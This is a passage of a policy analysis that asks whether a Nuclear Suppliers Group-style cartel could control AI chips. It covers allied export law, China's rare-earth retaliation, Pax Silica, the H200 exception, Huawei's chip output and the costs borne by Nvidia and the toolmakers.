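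The STRIDE Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced in April 2026, would require the State Department to seek this kind of alignment. Trade deals could reward it. Taiwan's agreement with the United States, for example, gives Taiwan better access to the American market and requires it to write the foreign direct product rule into its own law. For allies that hold out, Just Security recommends the MATCH Act, which would give them 240 days to match American restrictions before the Commerce Department asserted control over their equipment exports. A 1951 law gave the original CoCom similar backing by threatening to end American aid to countries that sold controlled goods to the Soviet bloc.

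Lind and Mastanduno oppose a new CoCom. They argue that a formal group would force governments that depend on both Washington and Beijing to choose between them, or appear to choose. South Korea might decline to join, and the United States would then have to threaten it. Lind and Mastanduno prefer a short list and informal arrangements.

The two articles disagree mainly about whether allies would join willingly. Just Security calls membership voluntary but includes a penalty for staying out, which suggests some doubt that they would. The Dutch cabinet already opposes the MATCH Act as an infringement of sovereignty. Lind and Mastanduno say CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its list was narrow and Washington mostly deferred to its partners. But the 1951 law was also in force then, so the evidence from that decade doesn't show whether Washington's deference or the law's threat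 kept the members together.

### When the buyer can hit back

States that the NSG refuses to supply can seldom do its members much harm, but China can seriously harm countries that refuse it chips. China processes 90 percent of the world's rare earths, the metals used in high-performance magnets, and produces 99 percent of the world's gallium, which goes into some kinds of chips. Rare-earth processing scores 8,100 on Akimitsu's index, the same as advanced packaging. Gallium makes up so little of a chip's cost that even a large price rise would barely matter, but a manufacturer who can't get any can't make the chips that need it.

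China began to require export licences for gallium and germanium in 2023 and banned their sale to the United States in 2024. In April 2025 it responded to American tariffs by requiring licences for seven rare earths. That October, shortly after BIS issued its Affiliates Rule, Beijing announced its own version of the American foreign direct product rule, covering foreign-made goods that contained as little as 0.1 percent of Chinese rare earths by value. China also put pressure on American allies. Lind and Mastanduno report that it warned South Korea not to send American military contractors equipment that relied on Chinese rare earths.

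China's retaliation worked at least in part. By August 2025 the Trump administration had reversed its restrictions on Nvidia's H20 and on chip-design software, reportedly in exchange for easier access to minerals. In November China suspended its October rule and the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule.

China's control over these metals may be as temporary as the allies' control over chips. Akimitsu shows that it comes more from refineries than from geology. China has about half of the world's rare-earth reserves and Brazil a quarter, and Western plants that refine a third of the world's alumina recover almost none of the gallium in it. But building the missing refining capacity would take years, and until then a chip group would need a way to help any member China punished. The NSG offers no model for this, since its members have rarely had to protect one another from a customer.

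### Consent and compulsion

According to CSIS's 2025 survey, allied governments can generally put a chip or a machine on a national control list even if no international group has listed it. The Netherlands did so in 2023 under an article of EU law that permits national controls for public security. Japan used a 1949 trade law to require licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment.

Their other powers are narrower. EU countries have no equivalent of the American Entity List, a blacklist of named customers, and have to use sanctions law instead. Japan's list covers only organisations involved with weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. When CSIS wrote, no ally had anything like the foreign direct product rule. Without such a rule, a firm can avoid a control by producing abroad. After Japan tightened controls on exporting chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, for example,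 Japanese firms moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries.

Delays also weakened the controls. Japan and the Netherlands announced their equipment controls in March 2023, but Japan's didn't take effect until July and the Dutch ones until September. Chinese firms used the time to stock up on equipment. China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment that June and July, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022.

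CSIS concludes that a lack of legal powers can't fully explain why the allies lag behind. Willingness and enforcement must account for the rest. This finding supports the case for a suppliers' group, because allied export laws developed around the lists of bodies such as the NSG and Wassenaar. If the allies agreed on a common chip list, their officials would know how to apply it.

The United States can also get the same result through its foreign direct product rule, under which a Dutch or Korean company may need an American licence even if its own government has approved the sale. In December 2024 BIS extended the rule to foreign chipmaking equipment containing any American-origin chip. Chips made with American machines count as American-origin, which according to CSIS covers effectively every chip in the world. Countries can earn exemptions by adopting equivalent controls. A former Biden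 administration official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Netherlands had agreed to its restrictions only "under significant duress".

The NSG has no such means of compulsion, since a member that has consulted its partners may still approve the sale. Compulsion therefore solves a problem that the NSG has left open for fifty years, but it gives foreign firms a reason to avoid American parts. The US share of the world satellite market fell from 63 to 41 percent between 1998 and 2005, after strict American controls led foreign manufacturers to design out American components. China has also made it riskier for foreign companies to comply. Under regulations issued in April 2026, it can forbid those operating in China to comply with controls it considers improper, so ASML could face one legal order to refuse a sale and another forbidding it to refuse.

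### What Pax Silica requires

The closest existing thing to a chip suppliers' group is Pax Silica, a coalition for AI supply chains that the United States launched in December 2025. *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* (Bean) reports that by the summer of 2026 it included 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan. *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (Combs, 2026) lists the Netherlands among them, so all five main chip-supplying governments belong.

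The signatories of the *Pax Silica Declaration* have promised one another very little. They "encourage" partnerships on chips, minerals, energy and data centres, and "understand the importance of cooperation" in enforcing their "respective" policies on sensitive technology, which leaves each country with its own rules. The declaration has no control list, no duty to report refusals or to consult, and no named target. The NSG's guidelines aren't legally binding either, but they do set out what a licensing officer should ask. Bean notes that critics call the coalition non-binding and unfocused, though he still rates it highly.

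In November 2026 ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration, which aims to prevent unauthorised transfer and misuse of sensitive technology. It sets up five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). The signatories were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the UK, according to Combs's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026). The Netherlands, which has EUV lithography, and Taiwan, which has most leading-edge fabrication, did not sign. Singapore, Qatar and the UAE did, and a group would need data-centre hosts like these to control rented compute.

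China has reacted as though the declaration were an embargo. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accuses the signatories of "blockading the AI supply chain". The members therefore already face some of the diplomatic backlash that a CoCom would provoke, even though they don't have one.

### Exceptions by the leading member

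In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200 chips to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25 percent. Allied governments had no vote on the decision, though by then they had restricted their own chip toolmakers for more than two years at the request of the US.

Seven months later the United States signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with Saudi Arabia. The Arms Control Association's *From Rulemaker to Rulebreaker?* (2026) says the agreement could allow the kingdom to enrich uranium up to 20 percent, a short step from weapons-grade material. The Saudi crown prince has said that his country would acquire nuclear weapons if Iran did. The agreement does not require Saudi Arabia to accept the Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors wider access. A bilateral arrangement covers only declared sites where the two countries cooperate. In 2011,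 after years of American lobbying, the NSG had made more intrusive safeguards a condition for buying enrichment technology. The Arms Control Association, which campaigns for non-proliferation, argues that Washington is undermining the credibility of guidelines it championed.

Critics of the chip comparison can't use the H200 decision as proof that chips are different, because nuclear suppliers have made similar exceptions. The NSG exempted India in 2008, though its members at least agreed on that together. China has built more reactors in Pakistan since joining the group, claiming that an older contract covered them. The NSG has survived these exceptions, and most of its rules still apply to most buyers.

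The H200 decision is still a more damaging exception than those for India and Saudi Arabia, which were partners Washington wanted to favour, because China is the country the chip controls exist to restrain. The fee makes it worse, since a buyer cannot pay the NSG to waive safeguards, and an ally may fairly ask why its own firms should give up sales that Washington is willing to tax. Nvidia also supplies 86 percent of AI chips, so the other members have little left to withhold when the United States makes an exception. A group modelled on the NSG could have required Washington to consult its partners before the sale, but could not have stopped it.

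## Does withholding chips stop China, or build a rival industry at the suppliers' expense?

Supporters of selling H200s to China make a serious argument that if Chinese firms can't buy American chips, they will buy Chinese ones and so fund better Chinese chips.

### How a refusal could create a competitor

Critics argue that when export controls keep better foreign chips out of China, Chinese AI companies buy from Huawei and its smaller domestic rivals instead. The state, no longer trusting foreign suppliers, would add subsidies, and the chipmakers would spend the money on new designs and bigger factories. Eventually their chips would be good enough to sell abroad, and the foreign suppliers would have lost both the Chinese market and the power to constrain China by withholding chips.

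Customers give chipmakers useful information as well as money. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, describes how AI labs push Nvidia's chips to their limits and expose faults, which Nvidia then fixes. Chinese labs could do the same for Huawei. They are short of computing power, so they have a strong reason to get the most out of each chip, and they may be more willing than Western labs to share details of their models. Epoch AI thinks this process has barely begun.

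The weak point is the assumption that revenue leads to better chips. Money helps only if the chipmaker can also buy or make the machines and memory it needs. A suppliers' group that withheld only finished chips would not stop it from buying them.

It is also unclear how much of China's effort to build its own chip industry was caused by the refusals. Beijing set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, eight years before the American controls on AI chips. In 2025 Chinese regulators told large technology companies to stop buying a chip Nvidia had designed for them. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* notes that China pushed Google out in the 2010s partly to foster its own internet industry, when nobody was refusing to supply it. Refusals probably sped up a policy China would have followed anyway.

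### Huang against Patel

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared selling AI chips to China with arming North Korea. In an April 2026 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put the comparison to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, paraphrasing it as selling North Korea nuclear weapons and boasting that Boeing made the missile casings. Huang called this "lunacy". When Patel compared the chips to enriched uranium instead, Huang answered that Nvidia's product is "a chip that they can make themselves".

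Both companies have money at stake. Nvidia wants its Chinese customers back, and Anthropic gains if competing Chinese labs get fewer chips. Patel did not claim to have a settled view and was deliberately arguing against his guest.

Huang argued that China already has enough computing power. Anthropic had just restricted access to Mythos, a model that was alarmingly good at finding security flaws, and Huang said the company had trained it on a "fairly mundane" amount of capacity, of a kind abundant in China. Huawei, he said, had shipped "millions" of chips roughly as good as Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100. If each chip was weaker, Huawei could link more of them, and China had so much spare electricity that efficiency hardly mattered. Chinese researchers could also write better algorithms, which Huang said might bring tenfold gains, while chip manufacturing improves by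 about 25 percent a year.

Patel replied that quantity still matters after a country can train one dangerous model, because a million copies of an AI hacker are worse than a thousand. He cited estimates that China produced a tenth as much computing power as the United States. Chinese chips also used older memory, perhaps almost ten times slower, which matters because processors often sit idle waiting for data. He added that because Anthropic developed Mythos first, American companies had time to repair their software before anyone else had such a model.

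Patel also noticed that Huang seemed to claim both that Nvidia would beat Huawei in China because its chips were better and that China would do all the same things without them. Huang said that buyers with no better choice take the only one they have. That is true, but buyers of worse chips get less computing power unless they can get enough of them to make up the difference. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how many chips Huawei can make.

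Another of Huang's arguments doesn't depend on quantity. He wants Chinese developers to keep writing for Nvidia's software, CUDA, so that the models they give away run best on American hardware wherever people use them. Patel pointed out that Tesla and Apple had sold excellent products in China without preventing Chinese competitors. Huang thought computing platforms were much harder to leave than a brand of car.

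### What Huawei can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huang's "millions" was therefore a mild exaggeration for any one year. The gap is wider in computing power. Huawei's projected output for 2026 is equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4 percent as much computing power. These figures come from a model of memory supply and are very uncertain, but even the top of Epoch AI's range gives Huawei only 6 percent. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until 2030.

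Much of the weakness comes from manufacturing. Huawei depends on SMIC, China's leading foundry, which cannot buy EUV machines. SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process behind Nvidia's newest chips. SMIC can print finer patterns by exposing the same layer several times with older machines, but each extra pass takes time and adds chances for error.

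A single defect can ruin a whole piece of silicon, and larger pieces are more likely to contain one. In the simplest model, the share of usable pieces is e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area in square centimetres. If D is 0.2, 26 percent of pieces are usable at 6.65 square centimetres, the size in Huawei's 2025 flagship, the Ascend 910C, compared with 45 percent at 4 square centimetres.

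Huawei chose silicon dies of about 4 square centimetres for its 2026 flagship, the Ascend 950, probably because of manufacturing yield, according to Epoch AI. TSMC reportedly made much of the silicon in the older 910C, whereas the 950 relies far more on SMIC. The 950 has about half the performance of an H100, down from about three-quarters for the 910C, but Huawei has adapted it to the low-precision arithmetic that AI developers increasingly use.

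Memory is an even tighter limit in 2026. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects them to run out this year. Only about 240,000 of the year's 1.5 million Ascends will contain Chinese-made HBM, and half will use a slower kind of memory. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output would stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Chinese memory makers are expanding quickly, but even on optimistic assumptions Huawei would produce only 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of Epoch AI's forecast for Nvidia in 2028.

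Export controls hold China back mainly by restricting chipmaking tools and memory. When Washington refuses to let Nvidia sell to China, Huawei gains customers, but it can't make enough chips to serve them because Washington also keeps EUV machines and memory out of China.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* uses the shortage to argue against H200 exports. It estimates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. This is plausible, since an H200 does as much arithmetic as an H100 and three million is more than three times Huawei's output for the year. It also says that Huawei would make less than half of Nvidia's output even if it increased production a hundredfold by 2027. That does not fit Epoch AI's figures, because a hundred times 880,000 is 88 million, well over half of the just under 100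 million that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

### Matching 10,000 Nvidia chips

A Chinese lab would need about 33,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs to match 10,000 of Nvidia's B300s. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) rates a B300 at about 2.5 H100s and an Ascend 910C at 0.76, so the number needed is 10,000 × 2.5 ÷ 0.76.

The power figure comes from Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), the site runs 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts each. A building planned there for the Ascend 950DT, the version of the 950 with faster memory, would need about 3.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. The B300 figure is based on an assumed 2 kilowatts per chip, roughly what Nvidia's 72-chip cabinets draw per chip.

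| Chip | H100-equivalents per chip | Chips needed | Power (megawatts) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia B300 | 2.5 | 10,000 | 20 |
| Ascend 910C | 0.76 | 33,000 | 52 |
| Ascend 950DT | 0.49 | 51,000 | 91 |

Huang is right that China can afford the electricity. The 910Cs need an extra 32 megawatts, which costs about $14 million a year at 5 cents a kilowatt-hour. Buying the 10,000 B300s would cost about $400 million.

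Huawei can also link its chips well. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* describes a system that joins 384 Ascend 910Cs and delivers almost twice the computing power of Nvidia's 72-chip cabinet, using five times as many chips. Huawei's next system connects 8,192 chips. A system that size can't give every chip full-speed access to every other, so its performance depends on how well the software keeps related work on neighbouring chips.

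Finding 33,000 Ascends would not be hard either, since that is about 2 percent of Huawei's annual output. But 10,000 B300s are less than 0.2 percent of Nvidia's annual output, and American companies build on a much larger scale. Cottier and Bye estimate from satellite images of cooling equipment that Horinger has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Their range for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2's capacity. On the central estimate, Colossus 2 holds about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, which is more than Huawei's entire production for 2026.

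Chinese companies have larger plans. DeepSeek intends to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). That cluster would equal about 78,000 H100s, roughly the size of Horinger, and would use half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year. James (2026), in *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*, reports that the developer Z.ai has finished a gigawatt site that uses only Chinese chips and has switched on part of it. A gigawatt of Ascends would be several times the size of Horinger, but we can't tell from the site's power capacity how many chips are installed.

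### Running models, training them and needing fewer chips

DeepSeek already serves paying customers with Huawei's newest chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that the Ascend 950 handles substantial traffic for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model, producing about 138 tokens (word fragments) per second for each request. Patel's worry about a million AI hackers concerns this kind of work, running a finished model many times over.

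Training on Chinese chips is harder. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but it could not complete a run even with help from Huawei engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy and poorly documented. It predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years, though they can train on Chinese ones at extra cost when they have to.

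Huang told Patel that it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek came out on Huawei first. But the code DeepSeek released for the Ascend also supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so it doesn't lock users into Huawei. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad. Its cloud business has started renting out Ascend 950s overseas, though, which spreads Huawei's software without shipping any chips.

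Better algorithms are another substitute for chips, since they let a developer get the same result with less computing power. Epoch AI replies that advances which help Huawei's customers also help Nvidia's. This is a good reply if the aim is to stay ahead, but a poor one if the aim is to keep a particular capability, such as Mythos's hacking, out of China, because the number of chips needed for that capability keeps falling.

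The rate of algorithmic progress gives a rough estimate of how long withholding chips would delay a lab. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a lab with a tenth of its rival's computing power would have to wait about 27 months (log₂(10) × 8) for better algorithms to make up the difference. The real delay should be shorter, because the lab will acquire more chips in the meantime, including smuggled and rented ones.

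### Home-built centrifuges

Huang rejected the uranium comparison because China can make its own chips, but countries can make their own enriched uranium too. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, a 2014 article in International Security, MIT nuclear scientist R. Scott Kemp examined the history of gas centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, in twenty countries. He concluded that even many developing countries could, without foreign help, build simple centrifuges good enough to make bomb material. If so, export controls matter less than whether a government wants a bomb.

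Substitution is in one respect a worse problem for nuclear controls than for chip controls. Crude centrifuges waste electricity and often break down, but they can still produce uranium for a working bomb, whereas a country that relies on crude chips remains behind its rivals.

Chip controls also have a disadvantage that controls on centrifuges lack, because the substitute can be sold commercially. Huawei can sell to one of the largest technology markets in the world and use the revenue to pay for its next design, while a secret centrifuge plant has no customers. Civilian nuclear power is a partial parallel. After Canada cut off nuclear cooperation over India's 1974 test, Indian engineers finished a half-built Canadian reactor themselves and went on to build more than a dozen of the same type. The refusal led India to develop its own reactor industry, but this took decades and cost the suppliers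 little business elsewhere.

Substitution therefore weakens nuclear controls as well as chip controls. Both can only delay a capable and determined buyer, but delay can still be worth having. Lisa Langdon Koch's *Frustration and Delay*, a 2019 study in Security Studies, found that supply controls slowed nuclear weapons programmes but seldom stopped them. A government that is still years from a bomb may fall, change its mind or give in to pressure. Libya bought centrifuge parts on the black market but gave up its programme in 2003, before it had a working enrichment plant.

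China is unlikely to abandon AI in the same way, so a delay is valuable only if other countries use the time. Patel's example was that American companies could repair their software before others had a model like Mythos. Two years might also be enough to develop safeguards or negotiate an agreement. If nobody does any of this, the controls mostly postpone the problem, and China may end up with a stronger chip industry.

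Suppliers can still realistically aim to keep AI chips from smaller buyers. A terrorist group or a poor, isolated state has no domestic market that could support a chip line like Huawei's Ascend, and Huawei can't yet supply even its Chinese customers. The substitution argument is about China, so it has little force against a suppliers' group with the narrower purpose that Hendrycks and colleagues propose.

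### What the suppliers give up

China provided 13 percent of Nvidia's revenue, about $17 billion, in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. When the United States began requiring licences to export the H20 chip to China that April, Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments. It expected to lose $8 billion of sales in the following quarter. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said at the time that the Chinese market for AI chips would soon be worth $50 billion a year.

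Nvidia has nevertheless grown rapidly without data-centre sales to China. Its revenue for the latest quarter was $115.8 billion, up 103 percent from a year earlier, and at that rate it takes in $17 billion every two weeks. It forecasts $130 billion for the next quarter, assuming no data-centre computing revenue from China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Washington had by then permitted H200 sales for nearly a year, so American permission alone has not restored the business.

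Most of the chips that Nvidia can't sell to China go to other buyers, because demand exceeds what the whole supply chain can produce, as Huang told Patel. The H20 was an exception because Nvidia had designed it for China, but it still sold about $650 million worth to a customer outside China. Losing the Chinese market would hurt Nvidia more once the shortage ends, and Huang expects each bottleneck in chip production to clear within two or three years.

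Opponents of controls also warn that lost sales mean less research. Boston Consulting Group predicted in 2020 that a complete ban on selling chips to Chinese customers would cost American chip companies 37 percent of their revenue and force deep research cuts. Nvidia shows no sign of such cuts. It expects operating expenses, including all its research, of about $11 billion next quarter, or 8 percent of expected revenue. It returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the latest quarter, so it could double its research budget without any Chinese customers.

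Toolmakers have more reason to worry. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 41 percent in 2024, after the controls began, because Chinese factories rushed to buy the older machines that were still legal. The existing rules have therefore cost ASML less than a ban on those machines would. China's share fell to about a third in 2025, and in January 2026 ASML expected about 20 percent for the year. China accounted for about 40 percent of revenue at Japan's Tokyo Electron in the year to March 2025, and 34 percent at the American firm Lam Research in the year to June.

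The MATCH Act would press allies to adopt such a ban, and toolmakers couldn't replace the lost sales as easily as Nvidia can. The AI boom has raised demand most for the newest equipment, while Chinese factories buy many older machines to make ordinary chips. Dutch and Japanese firms would bear much of the cost of keeping China behind, while American AI companies would get much of the benefit.

The NSG's members have never had to share costs this large. All the natural uranium that the world's power reactors use in a year would cost roughly $14 billion at $80 a pound, about the price in late 2025, and Nvidia's data-centre business earns that much revenue in twelve days.
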